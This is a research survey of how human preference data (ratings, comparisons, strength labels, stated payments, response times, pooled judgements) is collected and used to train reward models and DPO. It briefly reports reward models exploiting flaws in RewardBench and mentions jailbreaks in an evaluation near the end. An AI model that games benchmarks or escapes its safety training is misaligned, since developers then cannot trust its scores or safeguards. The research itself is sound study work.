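By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench. Wang and colleagues explain in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that the best reward models were scoring above 95% and that models could exploit flaws in the test. In the maths questions, for example, right and wrong answers were formatted differently. GPT-4 had also picked some of the "correct" answers, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

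HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models. NVIDIA required annotators to have relevant degrees for the science questions, software engineering work experience for the code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. After similar filtering, κ was 0.890. NVIDIA collected no new ratings alongside these preferences, so the dataset can't be used to repeat the matched test. This fits the usual practice described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which developers train on rankings and often keep ratings only as metadata.

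The newer results cast some doubt on the older ones. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, the final version of NVIDIA's combined model scored 70.7%. A reward model trained only on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons, starting from a newer Llama model, scored 77.3%. The newer starting model may explain the whole gap, but these scores give no evidence that combining the formats helps on harder questions.

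The content of the comparisons mattered much more than format had. With the same format and starting model, reward models trained only on the coding pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference scored 73.5% on RM-Bench, while those trained only on the non-English pairs scored 82.4%. NVIDIA had asked its coding annotators to consider comments and style as well as correctness, but the coding questions in RM-Bench test only correctness.

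A better score for the reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant, either. When NVIDIA used the reward model trained on non-English pairs to train a Llama model, the Llama model's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 69.8. A reward model trained on the English pairs scored lower on RM-Bench (79.9%) but raised the Llama model's Arena Hard score to 87.0. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets with AI judges, reports that pairs labelled by a judge with a RewardBench score of 84.0 trained better models than pairs labelled by a reward model with a score of 94.3. The tie between ratings and comparisons on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that they train equally good assistants.

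*AIR* also found that AI judges produced the best training pairs when they scored each response separately, without comparisons or elaborate guidelines. NVIDIA's DPO experiment with human judgements had the opposite result, so advice about AI judges may not apply to people. One possible reason for the difference is that an AI judge's scores aren't affected by fatigue or by forgetting what a 3 means, but its comparisons can depend on which response comes first, as GPT-3.5's did.

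### Why the formats complement each other

Fageot and colleagues, who treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral response, offer a mathematical account of what each format contributes. Their model, SCoRa (short for Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), learns a score $\theta$ for each real response and a threshold $\theta_0$, the score of the neutral one. For simple choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, with suitable units, this gives

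$$P(b \text{ beats } c)=\sigma(\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad P(\text{thumbs up for } b)=\sigma(\theta_b-\theta_0)$$

If summaries B, A, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold is 0.8, their chances of a thumbs up are 77%, 55%, 43% and 14%. Ratings give the scores a zero point, which comparisons lack.

But a single threshold separates two excellent responses poorly. Responses with scores of 5 and 4 would get a thumbs up 98.5% and 96.1% of the time, so it would take about 350 ratings of each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 73% of the time, so about 15 comparisons would give equally strong evidence.

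Fageot and colleagues tested the idea entirely in simulation, with 100 items and no human judgements. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and covered items at random, mixing them brought no benefit, and comparisons alone had a slight edge. Mixing did help under three conditions:

- Comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings.
- Errors about the best items counted far more than errors about the rest.
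- Ratings came first and steered the comparisons towards items that looked good.

In the most favourable case, where the items also belonged to five known groups, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The split made little difference as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget. However, that budget was enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and the gains were largest when budgets were high. A response in a preference dataset usually gets only a few judgements, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

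In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, including brushwork and composition. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5, rested for two days, then compared 612 pairs of them. The same people therefore used both formats, unlike in the study by Bansal and colleagues, which the researchers mistakenly cite as having used the same annotators for both.

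The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's orders are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The comparisons had an advantage, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but got only one rating per quality. A fairer check converts the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs using the converted ratings and 42.4% using direct comparisons. The experts always did the comparisons second, though, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped them agree.

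The ratings varied a lot between experts, even though everyone could consult reference paintings for each point on the scale. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. But the experts gave nearly the same score to some paintings, and the researchers used these as anchors. They used the comparisons to determine the order and the anchors to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale. They did this with two statistical methods, whose scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the anchors.

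These findings all concern paintings and may not apply to summaries. Zhao and colleagues cite one result about text, from a machine translation study by Yixiao Song and colleagues. People in that study agreed more when they compared translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

The comparisons also took far more expert time, about 108 hours against about seven for the ratings. One expert's comparisons took roughly seven hours and produced an order that correlated at 0.86 with the order from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and produced an order that correlated at 0.91 with the order from all five experts' ratings. These correlations measure stability within each format, not accuracy, and each uses a different reference order. But for a developer with a fixed number of hours, they support rating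 everything first and comparing only the good responses that the ratings can't separate.

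## What a ranking leaves unsaid about how much better a response is

An annotator compares B with C, checks the meeting note and picks B because C has the wrong deadline. The same annotator then picks B over A because A is two sentences too long. The dataset records each choice as one win for B, even though someone who relies on C may miss the deadline, while someone who reads A loses a few seconds.

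How much better one response is than another matters because training can't improve everything at once. A change that makes dates more reliable on one prompt may make summaries longer on another, and a developer has to know which effect is more important.

### Why agreeing on every comparison isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it has.

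Two people can rank the responses to every prompt the same way and still prefer different models. Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Summarizing a meeting note, Model 1 gets the deadline right and Model 2 gets it wrong. Summarizing a news article, Model 2 keeps to the three sentences requested and Model 1 writes five. Ann and Ben both prefer the summary with the right deadline and the one with three sentences. But Ann schedules projects, so she prefers Model 1 overall. Ben pastes summaries into a layout with room for three sentences, so he prefers Model 2.

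Ann and Ben agree on every comparison, so they would produce identical datasets. A training method would return the same model from either dataset, and that model can't suit both of them.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that a person's preferences between models are consistent enough for a sum to represent them:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the chance that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is what that response is worth. If the deadline is worth 5 to Ann and the length is worth 1, Model 1 is 4 ahead. With Ben's values, which are the reverse, it is 4 behind. Comparisons show which response is worth more on each prompt, but not by how much.

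The theorem matters only when there is a trade-off. If training could produce a third model with the right deadline and the right length, Ann and Ben would both choose it, and their comparisons would be enough to find it. To see whether trade-offs happen in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of those increases could come from mislabelled pairs or overfitting, so 27% is probably an overestimate of how often real trade-offs occur.

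The theorem also assumes that the method must work for every possible set of preferences. DPO gives every comparison equal weight, so a developer who already knows that facts matter more than length can collect more comparisons about facts. But the developer can't learn that weighting from the comparisons.

### Why win rates don't measure importance

The proof assumes each label is fixed and free of error. Real annotators disagree and change their minds, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this variation to infer how strongly one response is preferred to another. If B beats A 73% of the time, the model puts their scores 1 point apart, and if B wins 99% of the time, 4.6 points apart.

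Raters can agree almost unanimously on which response is better whether the difference is trivial or vital. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair of responses that differ only by an obvious spelling error with a pair in which one response contains dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same value.

Win rates can also make a minor fault look worse than a serious one, because they partly measure how easy a fault is to notice. Suppose many annotators don't check the deadline, and B beats C only 55% of the time. The inferred gap is then 0.2 points, and the model scores A's extra length as five times as bad as C's wrong deadline.

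Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so they don't contain win rates. A single win for B is consistent with a true win rate of 55% or 99%. Even five judgements per pair don't help much, since all five annotators would prefer B 95% of the time if the true rate were 99%, and 59% of the time if it were 90%.

A reward model trained on one judgement per pair can learn something about the strength of a preference from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that fitting each label separately could push the gap between two scores towards infinity, but a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores. If the data contain many summaries with wrong dates and annotators reject nine in ten of them, the network can learn a rejection rate of roughly 90% without seeing any pair twice. In simulations where the true gaps were known, ordinary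 Bradley-Terry training recovered some information about their sizes.

Repeated or pooled choices are most useful when errors are random and equally common across prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{q_x}\right)$$

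where $q_x$ is the amount of noise in people's choices on prompt $x$. A gap of 1 with noise of 0.5 gives a win rate of 88%, and so does a gap of 4 with noise of 2. Unlimited repetition would therefore reveal only the ratio of gap to noise. It would show the relative size of two improvements only if both prompts had the same noise, which is unlikely when one is a vague creative request and the other is a sum.

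The errors may not be random either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts. More judgements from the same annotators would have made the original verdicts look more certain without correcting them.

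### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, a question economists use to value goods that have no market price. Amounts of money are evenly spaced, unlike the points on most rating scales, and people can use the same unit for errors as different as a wrong deadline and a clumsy sentence.

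Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They said naming an amount made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. In some cases, instead of using dollars, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers divided each person's figures by that person's standard deviation.

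They then changed DPO so that it aims for a gap of a particular size. For a payment $p$ to move from response $y$ to a better response $y'$, the loss is

$$L=\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\rho(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}-p\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is again the original model. Ordinary DPO always gains by widening the gap a little more. This version, called cardinal DPO, stops when the gap matches the payment. Whitfill and Slocum prove that reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to such payments finds the preferred model, provided that the payments are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of responses.

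The study's most direct test did not involve training a language model. Annotators saw two imaginary models that differed on three prompts, judged each pair of responses, and then said which model they preferred overall. Suppose an annotator values Model 1's response $5 more on one prompt and Model 2's response 50 cents more on each of the other two. Ordinary DPO favours Model 2 because it wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours Model 1 because it takes the size of each win into account.

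Over 401 cases, cardinal DPO chose the model the annotator preferred 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83.3% of the time. The methods chose different models in 48 of these cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of the 48 and ordinary DPO in 16, with some ties counted as right for both. This is good evidence that stated payments contain information that comparisons lack. However, the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may have inflated the gap.

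The evidence from real training is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the new dataset, once with each method. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the trained model favoured the response that annotators had preferred.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
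| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and much worse on style, as we would expect if it were prioritising. But guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the weight that keeps the model close to the original. At a lower $\beta$, cardinal DPO scored 65.0% on all pairs and ordinary DPO scored 50.0%. At a higher $\beta$, both scored 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won about 55% more contests than ordinary DPO, but both models lost more than 90% of their contests.

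The advantage was much larger in a simulation, where cardinal DPO did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as rankings. But the simulation used a reward model to supply the exact size of every gap, without the noise in human answers.

The annotators did not actually pay the amounts they stated. If they all overstate what they would pay by the same proportion, the choice of model doesn't change. Misjudging some improvements more than others is harmful because it can change that choice. For example, an annotator who will never attend the meeting may put a low price on the right deadline, however much it matters to the person who wrote the prompt.

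Wealth causes a similar problem, since $5 means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Dividing each annotator's figures by their standard deviation removes that difference. Like subtracting each annotator's mean rating, though, it can also remove real differences, for example if one annotator received mostly medical questions. Pooling judgements raises the separate question of whether one person's strength of preference can be added to another's. On a small shared set, the annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time, and each training pair had a figure from only one annotator.

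### Slightly better, much better

A cheaper option is to add a few words to the comparison, as NVIDIA did. Its labels of slightly better, better and much better give each pair a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. There are two common ways to use it, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

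The *margin loss*, which Meta used for Llama 2, trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The *scaled loss*, which NVIDIA introduced, has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

Suppose the reward model scores response B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0.5, and an annotator calls B slightly better than A and much better than C. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes apart the two scores in each pair.

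| Pair | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B slightly better than A | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| B much better than C | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The ordinary loss trains the reward model more strongly on length than on the deadline, because the model already assigns a higher probability to B beating C. The other two losses train it more strongly on the deadline.

When Wang and colleagues added preference strength to the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons, the reward model's RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7 with the scaled loss but stayed at 91.5 with the margin loss. In DPO, neither loss changed the assistant's Arena Hard score by more than 0.2 points.

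The scaled loss had mixed results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained three smaller models on each of two NVIDIA datasets. It beat the margin loss in five of the six cases on RewardBench, but lost in four of the six on RM-Bench. Both tests give every question one point, whether the wrong answer is slightly clumsy or dangerous. They can show whether strength labels help a reward model pick the better response, but not whether the model has learned which wins matter most.

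Someone also has to choose the weights. NVIDIA's weights make "much better" count three times as much as "slightly better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, with weights of 1, 3 and 10. Under the first scheme, four slight improvements in length outweigh one corrected deadline, and under the second it takes eleven. The annotators' labels can't be used to determine which scheme is right, because they rank "much better" above "slightly better" without specifying by how much.

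Afsharrad and colleagues' model learns a series of thresholds from the data along with the scores. A label such as "better" means that the gap between two responses probably falls between two particular thresholds. The most successful version had the highest overall score in seven of twelve comparisons with other methods. It also predicted annotators' exact strength label for 29.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 16.1% for the best method that fitted thresholds after training. However, these thresholds describe how annotators use the labels, which may not match how much the improvements are worth. They also cannot separate two pairs in the top category. An annotator could label both a corrected deadline and a corrected drug dose "much better" but value them at $5 and $500.

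Khorasani and colleagues tested strength labels together with their idea that some prompts are noisier than others. On 800 prompts, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained by DPO with a margin beat one trained by ordinary DPO 54.8% of the time. With a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 50.6%, which is no real gain. Correcting for response length as well raised the larger model's win rate to 56.6%, and adding a learned noise level for each prompt raised it to 65.3%. A reward model judged the comparisons, and each method had a single training run. The researchers caution that the learned noise level may reflect errors in their models as well as uncertainty among annotators.

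*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to measure strength, without a scale. An annotator sees two preferences, possibly from different prompts, and says which is stronger. Ann's preference for the right deadline over the wrong one is stronger than her preference for three sentences over five, while the reverse is true for Ben, so they would answer differently even though they agree on every ordinary comparison. The annotator still makes a simple either-or choice, but Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not apply, because it covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

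Training then uses the gap in the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. With 5,000 preferences, this method beat ordinary DPO in 62.2% of contests, compared with 56.9% for margins based on numerical scores. GPT-4.1 supplied the judgements about strength and a reward model picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. For each judgement, a person would have to read two prompts and four responses, which could take far longer than the few extra seconds needed to name a price.

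### Response time

Annotation software can record how long each choice takes at almost no cost, and people tend to choose faster when they have a clear favourite. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. With the threshold set to 1 and a gap of $r$ between the options, the chance of choosing the better one and the average decision time are

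$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}},\qquad E[T]=\frac{\tanh r}{r}$$

The better option has a 98.2% chance of being chosen when the gap is 2 and a 99.97% chance when it is 4. These gaps are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because even with the smaller one the worse option wins only about once in 55 tries. The average response time, however, falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. In theory, response time is therefore most informative when choices are nearly unanimous and win rates are least informative. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward functions, using response time greatly reduces the error in estimating large gaps. Their experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images, which people can take in much faster than two long responses.

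Kaufmann and colleagues train a reward model to give bigger score gaps to choices that annotators made more quickly. They compare times only within one annotator's work, since some people read faster than others. In simulations, this method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. But it performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements per pair.

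The same method did better with other signals. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and training with agreement took about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary method. But a developer who would otherwise buy one judgement per pair would spend far more on four than the smaller number of pairs would save. Agreement is another kind of win rate, so it can't distinguish the spelling error from the medical one.

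Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the response times failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to record strength, categories and reasons, which made them spend longer on each pair. A simpler task might give cleaner times, but some faults would still take longer to find than others. One annotator might check C against the note, find a serious fault and pick B, while another picks C at a glance because it reads well. A method based on response time would treat the faster choice as the stronger preference.

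## What happens when many people's judgements are pooled

A price or a label such as "much better" records how strongly one person feels, but most preference datasets mix the judgements of many people. Developers train one reward model on the mixture. The model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the judge's identity. If Ann prefers the longer of two summaries and Ben prefers the shorter, the model still gives each summary a single score.

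### Error, unclear instructions and different values

Two annotators can disagree because one made an error, such as not checking the deadline in C. They can also disagree because the prompt or guidelines can reasonably be read in more than one way, or because the annotators want different things from a response. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which has a pattern that a model could learn. Differences in what people want are usually systematic, but so are some errors, like those of the hurried annotators who always pick C.

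Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, estimated how often various causes led annotators to disagree, using MultiPref and all the HelpSteer2 ratings, including those NVIDIA had excluded. On 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

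| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command line and asked what to do next. The last row covers faults that some annotators probably missed or thought minor. The researchers assigned these labels from their own reading of the pairs and agreed only moderately with one another (κ of about 0.6), but carelessness still doesn't look like the main cause of the annotators' disagreements.

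The usual ways of combining judgements affect each kind of disagreement differently.

| Source | Majority vote | Averaging | Dropping disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Corrects it if most people were right | Dilutes it | Removes it, along with the judgement of anyone who caught the fault |
| Unclear instructions | Keeps only the commoner reading | Gives a middling score that may fit neither reading | Removes prompts that could teach a model to ask what the user meant |
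| Different values | Gives the larger group everything | Makes a divisive response look mediocre | Hides the split |

Majority votes correct random errors very well. If each annotator independently has an 84% chance of picking the better response, a majority of five picks it 97% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance of noticing C's wrong deadline, and those who miss it pick C, the majority is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

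When annotators disagree because their values differ, averaging their scores hides the disagreement, because a response that half of them score 4 and half score 0 gets the same average as one that everyone scores 2. Dropping the item, as NVIDIA did with widely disputed pairs, leaves no record of the disagreement.

Reward models trained on combined labels score two responses almost as far apart when people disagree about which is better as when they agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem, because using a small gap to identify disputed pairs was still slightly worse than chance.

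### How a third response can change the winner

Suppose 100 people judge three answers to a question. X is brief, Y is detailed, and Z is a rambling version of Y. Sixty people want a brief answer and rank them X, Y, Z. Forty want detail and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 60 to 40 |
| X against Z | X wins 60 to 40 |
| Y against Z | Y wins 100 to 0 |

X wins most of its comparisons with both Y and Z, but Y has the most wins overall, with 140 to X's 120 and Z's 40. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by total wins. Here it scores Y 0.31 points above X and predicts that Y will beat X 58% of the time, although Y won only 40% of their comparisons.

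If the developer removes Z, only the 60–40 result is left and X comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y and nobody ever ranked Z first. So whether the language model learns to be brief or detailed depends on whether the candidate set includes a rambling answer.

Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training follows this rule whenever the data leave out *hidden context*, which is information that affected the judgements, such as who the annotator was or which of two criteria the annotator was using. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

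The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty who want brevity falsely rank Y last, Y's total falls to 80 and X wins with 120. Annotators rarely know enough to do this, but an organised group rating a public chatbot might.

The rankings are not enough to determine whether X should have won. Suppose the sixty value X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the forty value Y at 1 and X at 0. Y's average value is 0.94 and X's is 0.6, so Y is the better choice. Now suppose the sixty value X at 1, Y at 0.1 and Z at 0, while the forty value Y at 1, Z at 0.95 and X at 0.9. X's average is now 0.96 and Y's is 0.46, so X is the better choice. Both populations would produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such data. They also prove that Bradley-Terry can get that order wrong even when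 the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, as in the second population.

One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.05 units of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 1 unit, including it adds 0.16 units per user on average. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

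Except with some unusual distributions, pooling gives the right order if people's departures from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This could be true when people make random errors in judging equally difficult summaries, but it isn't true of advice about the Pell Grant, because people differ much more over the value of that advice than over most advice.

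### How much average value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use *distortion* to measure how much value a training method can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the value they could have had.

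In their model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $u$ is that person's own value. A higher $\beta$ means that people choose what they value more reliably. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight from earlier formulas.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

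when there are many possible responses. For $\beta=5$, this is 2.53, even with unlimited data.

Suppose 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With $\beta=5$, the first response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority picks it nearly every time and the majority rejects it only somewhat more often than not. The other responses split their comparisons with each other evenly. The win rates therefore barely distinguish the responses, even though the first has an average value of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

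RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, their distortion is at most the square of the formula, or 6.4 for $\beta=5$. When training must keep the model close to the original, distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. This can happen because Bradley-Terry fits the most frequent comparisons best, but staying close to the original may leave the model choosing mainly between two responses that annotators rarely compared.

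*Nash learning from human feedback* matches the formula even with that limit. Its goal, mentioned earlier for cycles, is a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted model. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would always give X, whether or not Z was included. X is the better answer for the second population and the worse one for the first, so Nash learning reduces the worst possible loss without recovering the missing information.

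Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, also fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different needs. The top-ranked language model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much value ordinary training loses.

### How much it matters who judges

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built PRISM, the source of the prompts in two experiments described earlier, to study differences between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited people born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and held 8,011 conversations with models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

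The models' ranking varied with who was rating and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation could come from what people asked about, since they chose their own prompts. But the researchers also found that people preferred different answers even to some nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?"

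Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew random groups, found each group's highest-rated model, and measured how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a worse model. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most widely chosen model would be an American participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three other models picked at random.

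Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after training in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, with about three people rating each response. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the five-point scale.

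In one study, researchers used DPO to train seven models on feedback from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered a toxicity score by 0.035, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised an emotional awareness score by 0.046. The way the researchers combined the ratings had a much larger effect than whose ratings they used.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
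|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains a useful signal. In their table, keeping every rating did better than taking the majority vote or requiring unanimity, but averaging the ratings did about as well. The unanimous set was also much smaller, because raters differed at least slightly on about 85% of responses. GPT-4o-mini scored every trained model for toxicity by a single standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping disagreement served the different groups better.

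### Recording who judged

The simplest remedy is to store a code for each annotator, as PRISM does, and to have several people judge the same prompts, as in Community Alignment. In the coin-toss example, a second comparison from each person would help show whether their values differ. If everyone had the same values, half of the people who picked the unusual response once would pick it again. In this group about 62% would, which suggests that people have different values despite the even split. Standard training doesn't use this pattern, so the developer also needs a method that does.

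If the developer knows which groups users belong to, the model can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Ordinary Nash learning gave the worst-off group about 78% of the value of its best single choice (an average distortion of 1.28), and the new method gave it about 93% (1.08). Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing responses, and the method needs to know each user's groups both in training and in use.

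Telling an existing reward model which group a person belongs to may not be enough to make it reflect that group's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences didn't fix this.

A more ambitious approach is to model each annotator. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or stay neutral. The annotators also watched replays of their work and explained their choices aloud. The researchers then gave a language model up to eight examples from one annotator and had it predict that person's other judgements.

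With eight examples and the spoken reasons, the recommended setup correctly predicted 58.1% of judgements about harmlessness and 55.8% of those about helpfulness. Without examples, the same model got 48.2% and 50.0% right. Across all setups, examples from the person whose judgements were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 and 4.4 percentage points, so the models learned something about individuals.

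But averaged over the setups, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common label. They were least accurate for people who often disagreed with the others, the same people pooling is most likely to override. The experiment used models several generations old, so current ones might do better.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict how much people's scores vary, without knowing who anyone is. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to give each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

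$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A large $s$ means that hidden context has a strong effect on how people judge the response.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The new reward model did no better when they used its average scores. When they instead used a score near the bottom of each predicted range, the best version's failure rate fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

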